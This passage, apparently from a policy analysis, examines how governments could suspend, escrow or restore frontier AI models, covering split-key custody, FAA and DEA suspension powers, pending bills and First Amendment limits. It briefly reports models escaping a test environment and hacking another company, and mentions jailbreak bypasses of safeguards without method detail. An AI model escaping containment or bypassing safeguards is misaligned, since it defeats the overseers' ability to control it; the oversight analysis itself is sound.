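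A **receiver** is a neutral person who manages property under a judge's supervision, typically because its owner is insolvent or suspected of fraud. Federal judges regard appointing one as an extraordinary measure. Unlike an officer who seizes a hard drive, a receiver can run a business, so customers could keep using the model during a dispute. The receiver would need the developer's engineers to cooperate, or would have to hire others able to operate the model. A federal receiver can take control of property in other US districts by filing papers there, but would probably need a Swedish court's help with weights stored in Stockholm.

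A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, which may include the version of a model that allegedly caused harm. If the company deliberately destroys that version to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume it would have hurt the company's case, or even decide the case against the company. The duty to preserve evidence does not require the company to stop offering the model. A judge can also order a company to keep more than it would choose to. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

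### Locking the weights with a split key

Suppose a developer and an agency agree to lock up a model but want to be able to restore it. The developer encrypts the weights with a long random key and deletes every unencrypted copy. A computer then splits the key into five shares and erases the original. The developer, the agency, a court, an escrow agent and an auditor each receive one share, and any three shares can rebuild the key.

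The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares in 1979. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) describes the method's main property: for a threshold *t*, any *t* shares reconstruct the secret, while *t* − 1 or fewer reveal nothing about it.

For a threshold of three, the computer chooses a random curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where *s* is the key. It gives the five holders the values of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Three points determine the curve, and the value at x = 0 is the key.

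Here is a small example in which the computer divides every result by 31 and keeps only the remainder. Let the key be 7, with a = 3 and b = 2. The shares are then 12 for the developer, 21 for the agency, 3 for the court, 20 for the escrow agent and 10 for the auditor. The first three holders can recover the key from the formula

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3)

which gives 36 − 63 + 3 = −24. Adding 31 gives 7. If only the developer and the agency combine their shares, they learn nothing, because each possible key from 0 to 30 fits their two numbers with a different value for the court's share. A real key is far too large to guess.

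Any three of the five holders can unlock the model, which makes ten possible groups. Blocking a release also takes three holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can go ahead.

| Situation | Holders who cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agency ends its order | Agency, developer and any other holder | Access returns |
| A judge vacates the order, but the agency won't help | Court, developer, and the escrow agent or auditor | Access returns |
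| The agency and the court both want the model locked | Developer, escrow agent and auditor | They can unlock it anyway, perhaps illegally |
| The government wants the model and the developer refuses | Agency, court, and the escrow agent or auditor | The government can get the weights |
| Three holders lose their shares | Nobody else can help | The weights are lost for good |

These results depend on how independent the holders are. If the developer pays both the escrow agent and the auditor, it may in practice control three shares. A judge can also order a private company to use or withhold its share, and punish it for refusing. The split key therefore doesn't replace legal authority, but it means a holder who wants to act alone must persuade two others or go to court.

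The parties could prevent the government from taking the model by adding a second layer of encryption that only the developer can remove. The developer could then block any release from escrow. That is reasonable while the developer is in business and wants its model back, but it would defeat the purpose of an escrow meant to protect customers if the developer fails.

The shares protect the key, but whoever stores the encrypted weights could still delete them, so there should be several encrypted copies in different places. Once three holders have rebuilt the key, any of them could keep it. To lock the model again, they would need a new key and would need to find every copy decrypted in the meantime.

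The scheme fails if anyone has another unencrypted copy. If Amazon had kept a working copy of Fable on Bedrock, it could have run the model without asking any of the five holders. An engineer with a forgotten backup could do the same on enough rented chips. A version saved shortly before training ended might be almost as good. An auditor can inspect the data centers on a list and compare the files' fingerprints, but can't prove the list is complete.

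### Proposals for shared custody

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a way to avoid creating unencrypted copies, called "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Only authorized chips could decrypt and run the finished model. A national regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators would hold the key, or several parties would have to approve a release together. The proposal mainly concerns permission to release new models, but a custodian could also suspend a model by withdrawing the key from the chips that run it. Model locking would require suitable chips and would not cover models already trained on ordinary ones.

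*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses arrangements in which nobody has the whole model. The parties can divide the weights so that each holds a different part. They can also split every weight into shares and compute answers together without ever assembling the model. A third option is to use a protected area of a chip that runs only an agreed program and gives each party evidence of which program is running.

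These methods improve on the five-share key because the parties can later end access again by ceasing to cooperate. But in the version that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines, all parties must agree, so each has a veto. Joint computation would also require a lot of communication between the parties for every answer, which is probably impractical for a frontier model with millions of users. The protected chip is more promising for a commercial service, if everyone trusts its manufacturer.

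The main argument for independent custody is that it makes a suspension both enforceable and reversible. The government doesn't have to trust the developer not to use the model secretly, and the developer need not fear losing the weights. *Proof of retention*, an essay on preserving old models, estimates that storing redundant copies for thirty years would cost roughly $10,000, well under 0.1% of the model's training cost.

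The essay nevertheless opposes escrow because it creates new copies of the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it has released, but outsiders can't check this. The essay proposes that a developer register a digital fingerprint of the weights and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the same file. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. An auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model, since a developer could otherwise register a file full of zeros.

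Having a developer prove that it still has the weights is a better solution than escrow if the only worry is that it will delete the model. This doesn't help to enforce a suspension, because the developer can provide that proof while running the model.

The risk of **theft** is a serious objection to any plan that adds a custodian. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that many people at a developer can access the weights because many teams work on a model. It describes the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target. An escrow agent that normally stores business software would need security comparable to a frontier developer's. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key reduces the risk, because a thief who steals only the encrypted file can't use it.

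**State control** is harder to guard against. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon would not have arisen if the government had controlled the weights. It reports that in October 2025 OpenAI proposed infrastructure on which the government could operate frontier models itself. Government custody would prevent a supplier from interfering with a military operation. But it would also remove a check on the government, because Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and autonomous warfare, would depend on officials choosing to respect them. An agency that holds the weights of a suspended model might also be tempted to use them while denying the public access.

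Locking away the weights can also prevent the developer from fixing the model. If a custodian had locked away every copy of Fable in June, Anthropic could still have trained its new classifier on examples of dangerous requests, but it could not have tested the complete system, which could have prolonged the order. A sensible custody agreement would let named engineers test the model on isolated computers under supervision, including foreign engineers if their expertise was needed. But a custodian would probably have added little in an 18-day dispute with a developer that was obeying the order.

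### Published weights

Escrow agents, cloud hosts and courts cannot control access to a model whose weights are already public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall such weights, and that users can bypass the model's built-in safeguards by training it further or jailbreaking it.

Every download of a model's weights is a complete copy. Someone who has one can run it without contacting the developer, make more copies at almost no cost, and keep it on a computer with no internet connection. The developer may not know who has it. A seizure order has to describe a particular place, so it can't cover copies whose locations are unknown.

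The license may also give users a legal right to keep the model. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 license in August 2025. That license is irrevocable, so OpenAI could remove the files from its website but could not normally withdraw permission already given.

Banning a model's official app can achieve little when its weights are public, as Italy's experience with the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights, including from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The ban stopped ordinary people from sending their data to DeepSeek through the app, but a company in Milan could still run the model on its own computers.

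A government still has some influence over who runs a published model. It can tell download sites to remove the files, which slows the spread to new users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are an obvious candidate because large models need many advanced chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in the weights that can identify a copy even after modification. With a reliable watermark, a cloud company could refuse to run a banned model, though it could not stop customers from running it on their own machines.

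A developer has the most control before publication. It can offer API access first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if no serious problem has appeared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends considering this staged release because publication is irreversible. At the API stage, a suspension order can still work much as it did in June. Once researchers have the weights, the order's effectiveness depends on each of them keeping their copy secure.

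## Proposals for a suspension power in statute

Lutnick imposed the June order without published criteria and lifted it on terms negotiated in private. Other federal agencies suspend dangerous products or businesses under statutes that Congress wrote for that purpose. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can suspend a company's registration to handle controlled drugs. Both powers have features that lawmakers could copy for AI and others that they should avoid.

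### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor sent false readings to a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in March 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA at first said it had no basis to ground the plane. On March 13 it obtained better satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage, which suggested that the two crashes might share a cause, and grounded the plane that afternoon. Under 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c), the FAA can issue an emergency safety order immediately and without notice, but it must begin a proceeding about the emergency at once.

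The order had no end date. It let the FAA permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, so Boeing could check its repairs in flight. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic had no similar exception for the foreign engineers who might have worked on Fable's safeguards.

In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it proposed to require and gave the public 45 days to comment. On November 18 it rescinded the order and issued a directive listing what airlines had to do to each plane before it carried passengers:

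- Install new flight-control software that compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once per event, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract.
- Install display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree.
- Move some of the wiring that controls the tail.
- Test the sensors, then make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator, so the rescission alone did not return any plane to service. American Airlines was the first US carrier to fly passengers on the MAX again, on December 29. European regulators made their own decision and cleared the plane a month later.

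The public could read these conditions but could not see all the evidence that the repairs worked. A passenger group, Flyers' Rights, sued for technical documents that Boeing had given the FAA, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold them as confidential business information.

Twenty months is a long time for an AI model, which its developer might replace sooner. But a grounding can be much shorter when the defect is easy to check. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 planes and approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, as long as the June order lasted. Each plane could fly again once it passed inspection.

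### Suspending a drug registration

Pharmacies, doctors and distributors need a DEA registration to handle controlled drugs such as opioids. The DEA normally has to hold a proceeding before it revokes a registration. But under 21 U.S.C. § 824(d), it can suspend the registration as soon as it starts that proceeding if it finds "an imminent danger to the public health or safety".

In 2016 Congress defined the "imminent danger" that the DEA must find before it can immediately suspend a company's registration to handle controlled drugs. The DEA must show that the company failed in its legal duties, for instance by not guarding against diversion to the black market. It must also show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that someone will die, suffer serious injury or abuse a drug unless the registration is suspended immediately. John Mulrooney, then the agency's chief administrative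 law judge, wrote that the definition made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a large distributor. A distributor is several steps away from the patient who overdoses, so the DEA can rarely show that the distributor's next shipment poses an immediate threat.

An AI developer is in a similar position because a model's answer harms someone only after a user acts on it. If Congress copied the drug definition, officials might be unable to suspend a model that was plainly helping attackers. A looser test, such as "national security risk", would cover that model, but it would also cover almost any other capable model.

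The DEA must include its findings about the danger in the suspension order. The registrant can ask for an early hearing, which the agency must grant as soon as reasonably possible. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the head of the DEA decides. By then, the registrant usually has to accept responsibility for what went wrong and show that it won't happen again. In the meantime, the DEA can place the registrant's drugs under seal, much as a custodian might hold a model's weights.

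The suspension lasts until the proceeding and any appeal end, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it. In February 2012 a federal judge in Washington briefly blocked the suspension of a Cardinal Health distribution center in Florida, but refused a longer injunction at the end of the month. In 2018 a judge in Louisiana temporarily blocked the suspension of another distributor, Morris & Dickson, and the DEA withdrew the order within weeks.

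The Morris & Dickson case also shows how a hearing can fail to protect the public. In 2019 an administrative law judge recommended revoking the company's registration, but the head of the DEA did not issue a decision until 2023, and the company kept shipping drugs in the meantime.

### Six parts of a suspension power

| | Aircraft grounding | Drug suspension | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An air-safety emergency | Imminent danger caused by the registrant's failures | A risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models |
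| Evidence | Tracking data and wreckage, described publicly | Findings stated in the order | Few or no facts in the letter |
| Duration | Until the FAA rescinds it | Until the case ends, the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it | "Until further notice" |
| Hearing | The FAA must begin a proceeding at once | An early hearing on request | None offered |
| Restoration test | A published list of repairs and training for the MAX | Evidence that the registrant can be trusted | None published |
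| Court review | An appeals court can modify or set aside the order | A court can dissolve the suspension | Probably only constitutional claims and claims that officials plainly exceeded their powers |

The restoration test is the hardest part to adapt. The FAA could list the required repairs because engineers had traced the crashes to a particular program and knew how it should work. Anthropic's classifier was a similar repair for one jailbreak, but nobody could have listed the repairs that would prevent the next one. The DEA judges the registrant instead of the product. When Lutnick lifted the June order, he judged partly the product and partly the company.

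A statute could combine these approaches more openly, so that the developer would know what it had to do. An agency could require the developer to block the reported technique, pass a fixed set of new tests within a stated number of days, and keep monitoring for related attacks.

### Amodei, Rasser and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to have more power over models than any agency clearly has now. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives "an early outline" of legislation based on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, third-party testing and evaluators embedded in each company. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

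*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the passage on blocking models from Amodei's proposal. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test each frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Officials could block a commercial release, or a company's own training and internal use, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That last phrase fairly describes what Anthropic went through in June.

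That passage concerns releases, so it may not cover a model customers already use. An earlier Anthropic plan does cover such models. It proposes FAA-style testing and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's rival plan gives its evaluator no power to block deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets the threshold at "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" and warns against overly broad regulatory power. On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably not have met that threshold.

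One of Amodei's suggested restrictions, a waiting period before a much more capable model can help develop the next one, would end automatically. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Customers could presumably use the model during that time, since the restriction applies only to its work on future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version for itself.

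Starting from the June order, Martijn Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and private pressure. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough funding, and safeguards against capture by the companies it reviews. The agency would choose a remedy in proportion to the problem. For Fable, officials might have ordered stricter classifiers on security questions, or restricted those questions to vetted users, and left everyone else's access unchanged. Allied governments could eventually recognize each other's reviews.

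Rasser's proposal would also have changed how officials handled Amazon's report. He objects that officials had no trusted procedure for checking the government's technical case and ended up taking one company's word over another's. He takes no position on whether that case was right.

Of the bills proposed, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to a true suspension power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

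Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The federal cybersecurity agency would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the trigger for a shutdown as a "covered incident", such as a loss of control, and notes concern that businesses could suddenly lose a model they depend on.

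| | Amodei's outline | Rasser's agency | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unacceptable risk to the public | A security problem that the agency has evaluated | An emergency such as loss of control |
| Source of evidence | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties, and company risk assessments | A standard review, the same for every developer | The incident itself |
| What the government could order | No release, or no further training or internal use | A remedy in proportion to the problem | A slowdown, another limit or a shutdown |

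Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. One of those models was unreleased, so a law that covered only public releases would not have applied to it. Amodei's proposed power over internal use would have applied, and a shutdown order could have, but neither would reach a copy of the weights outside the company's control.

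Amodei, Rasser and the two House members have said more publicly about stopping a model than about restoring it. Lieu promises "clear authority and process", but Roll Call's account of his bill mentions no hearing, no time limit and no test for switching a model back on. If the final law also lacked these, Homeland Security could repeat the June episode with a better legal basis. A developer could sue over a shutdown order, and the Administrative Procedure Act would apply unless the bill excluded it. That alone would be a significant improvement on ECRA for challengers.

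Other bills place more weight on prior approval or outside assessment:

- *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have licensed private bodies assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring.
- A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
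- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to forbid the deployment of an advanced system unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing program. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.
- In the previous U.S. Congress, senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

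Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. A bill with Republican sponsors, such as Lieu and Moran's, may have the best chance.

The European Union's AI Act already includes a power of this kind. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. The terms of Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick, by contrast, stayed private.

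### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but none appears to let a state agency order a model offline. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

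Two of these states considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, then dropped the ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

The California law may still have some indirect force, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances, the attorney general could penalize it for keeping the model available. A state could also ask a judge for an injunction under ordinary consumer-protection law.

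Congress might prevent the states from adding a suspension power. The September Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a House draft that would do so for three years. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". The case for a single federal decision is stronger for suspensions than for audits or reports. A developer that could not sort its users by nationality in one evening might also have trouble sorting them by state, so one state's order could make a model unavailable nationwide.

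### Are weights or answers speech?

The First Amendment is the main constitutional limit on any such statute. If running or publishing a model counts as speech, a law that requires permission first is a *prior restraint*, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome that presumption.

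The nearest precedent for software also involved export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper, but the State Department refused permission. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the courts never finally decided whether the original restriction was constitutional.

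Source code is a weak analogy for weights. Programmers write code partly for each other to read, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what Anthropic's engineers think. *GOVERNING AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A Lawfare article argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. It argues for strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

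A separate problem is that it is hard to say whose speech the model's answers are. Salib (2024) argues that they are nobody's, because the developer has not thought of most of what the model produces, and the person asking is no more the author of an answer than if another human had given it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as its favorite Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject.

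Salib's argument is persuasive about a single answer from a model, but he accepts that some protection remains. People use a model to write and to find things out, so withdrawing it can burden their own speech. In 2020, a judge took a similar burden seriously when she blocked the ban on WeChat. Mark and Scher also think that text generated by a language model is likely protected as a tool for human expression. They regard restrictions on API access and on publishing weights as administrative prior restraints.

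As in the TikTok case, much would depend on whether the government's reason concerned the content of speech. A suspension imposed because thieves could easily steal the model's weights would be easier to defend than one based on the model's answers, although instructions for an actual attack may have little or no First Amendment protection.

The courts might also never rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Others published similar information while the appeal was pending, and the government dropped the case about six months after the injunction. A suspended model could similarly lose its importance when a competitor releases one with the same abilities.

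### The Freedman safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for model weights, without waiting for the question of whether weights are speech to be settled. The safeguards he proposes come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case.

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, although the board conceded that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection against a mistaken refusal. It required three things:

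1. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove the opposite.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the film. Until a judge rules, it can only preserve the status quo, and only briefly.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Applying the first two rules to a model would reverse the positions in Legion's lawsuit. The agency would have to sue and present its evidence, and access would return if it missed the deadline. A developer negotiating with the same officials would not have to choose between keeping their goodwill and going to court. Delay would also no longer favor the government. In *Freedman* the Court pointed to an earlier Maryland case in which the first judicial ruling had taken four months.

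The rule about the status quo fits a new release better than a model already in use. Before a film opens, preserving the status quo means that nobody sees it for a few more days. For Fable on June 12, it would arguably have meant leaving the model on. A statute could require the agency to go to court before it suspends a deployed model. In an emergency, the agency could suspend the model first but would have to go to court within a few days.

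Courts do not always demand the full *Freedman* procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require it for park permits because the city regulated park use without regard to what people said there. A statute that required every developer to secure its weights might be treated the same way, but one that required officials to judge whether a model's answers were dangerous might not. Vagle's advice is therefore prudent even for a government that expects to win the argument about weights, since adding these protections in advance is a much smaller burden than losing the whole statute later.

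### Opponents of licensing

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would control their regulator. He told CBS News that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) objects to AI-specific regulation mainly on free-speech grounds and recommends relying on existing laws against defamation, fraud and discrimination.

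The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is reasonable. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Aviation, the model for Anthropic's earlier plan, also provides evidence for Sacks's view. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and a House committee found in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". The agency had expertise and legal power, yet it approved the plane and was then slower than most foreign regulators to ground it.

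Rasser replies that the June episode was a case of capture, because unverified claims by private companies determined what the public could use. This answers anyone who prefers the present arrangement to a new agency, but not an opponent who would deny the government both powers and rely on lawsuits after the fact. That opponent has to explain what should happen while a model is helping criminals attack hospitals, since the existing laws Coleman points to mostly provide compensation or punishment later. A judge can issue an emergency injunction, but only if somebody has a legal claim against the developer.

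Much of the objection is to licensing, which can be separated from suspension. Under licensing, every developer needs permission before it releases a model, and the agency can block a competitor by being slow. If the government only has a power to suspend, developers can release models without permission, and the government has to act and give reasons to stop a particular one. Lieu and Moran's bill is closer to a suspension power, although its kill-switch requirement would apply all the time. An opponent of licensing could therefore support a narrow emergency power without contradiction.

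### Whether hearings are too slow

Others worry that procedural requirements would keep a dangerous model in use. Attackers could use a serious jailbreak within hours of learning about it, while a contested hearing takes weeks. The developer would also know more about the model than anyone on the government's side, and could use every deadline to keep it running.

The first part of this objection can be met by holding the hearing afterward, as American law already allows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets inspectors shut a mine immediately if it endangers the public. The operator can ask for temporary relief and must get a response within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine, which they can skip if the danger has already ended.

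Under a similar statute, Lutnick could have acted on June 12 as quickly as he did. Anthropic could have asked for relief that night and received a reply by June 17. The order would have lapsed on July 12 unless a hearing had been held. Negotiations ended before July 12, so a reply within five days would have been far more useful to Anthropic than the hearing.

If a suspension expires automatically, a harmful model could return because officials missed a date. Congress could let the agency ask a judge for an extension, using classified evidence if necessary and giving the developer a summary. The judge would then decide whether to continue an order that already protects the public. This seems a better use of a court's time than asking it, as Legion did, to undo an emergency measure without knowing the government's reasons.

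A suspension is harder to review when nobody knows how to measure the alleged danger. Researchers could test Amazon's technique in days, but they could not prove within 30 days either that a model would escape its developer's control or that it never would. A statute would have to specify which side loses when neither can prove its case. *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government, while the FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing had shown that its repairs worked. The *Freedman* rule seems fairer for a model that millions of people use and that has caused no serious harm, but the aviation rule is easier to defend after a loss of control.
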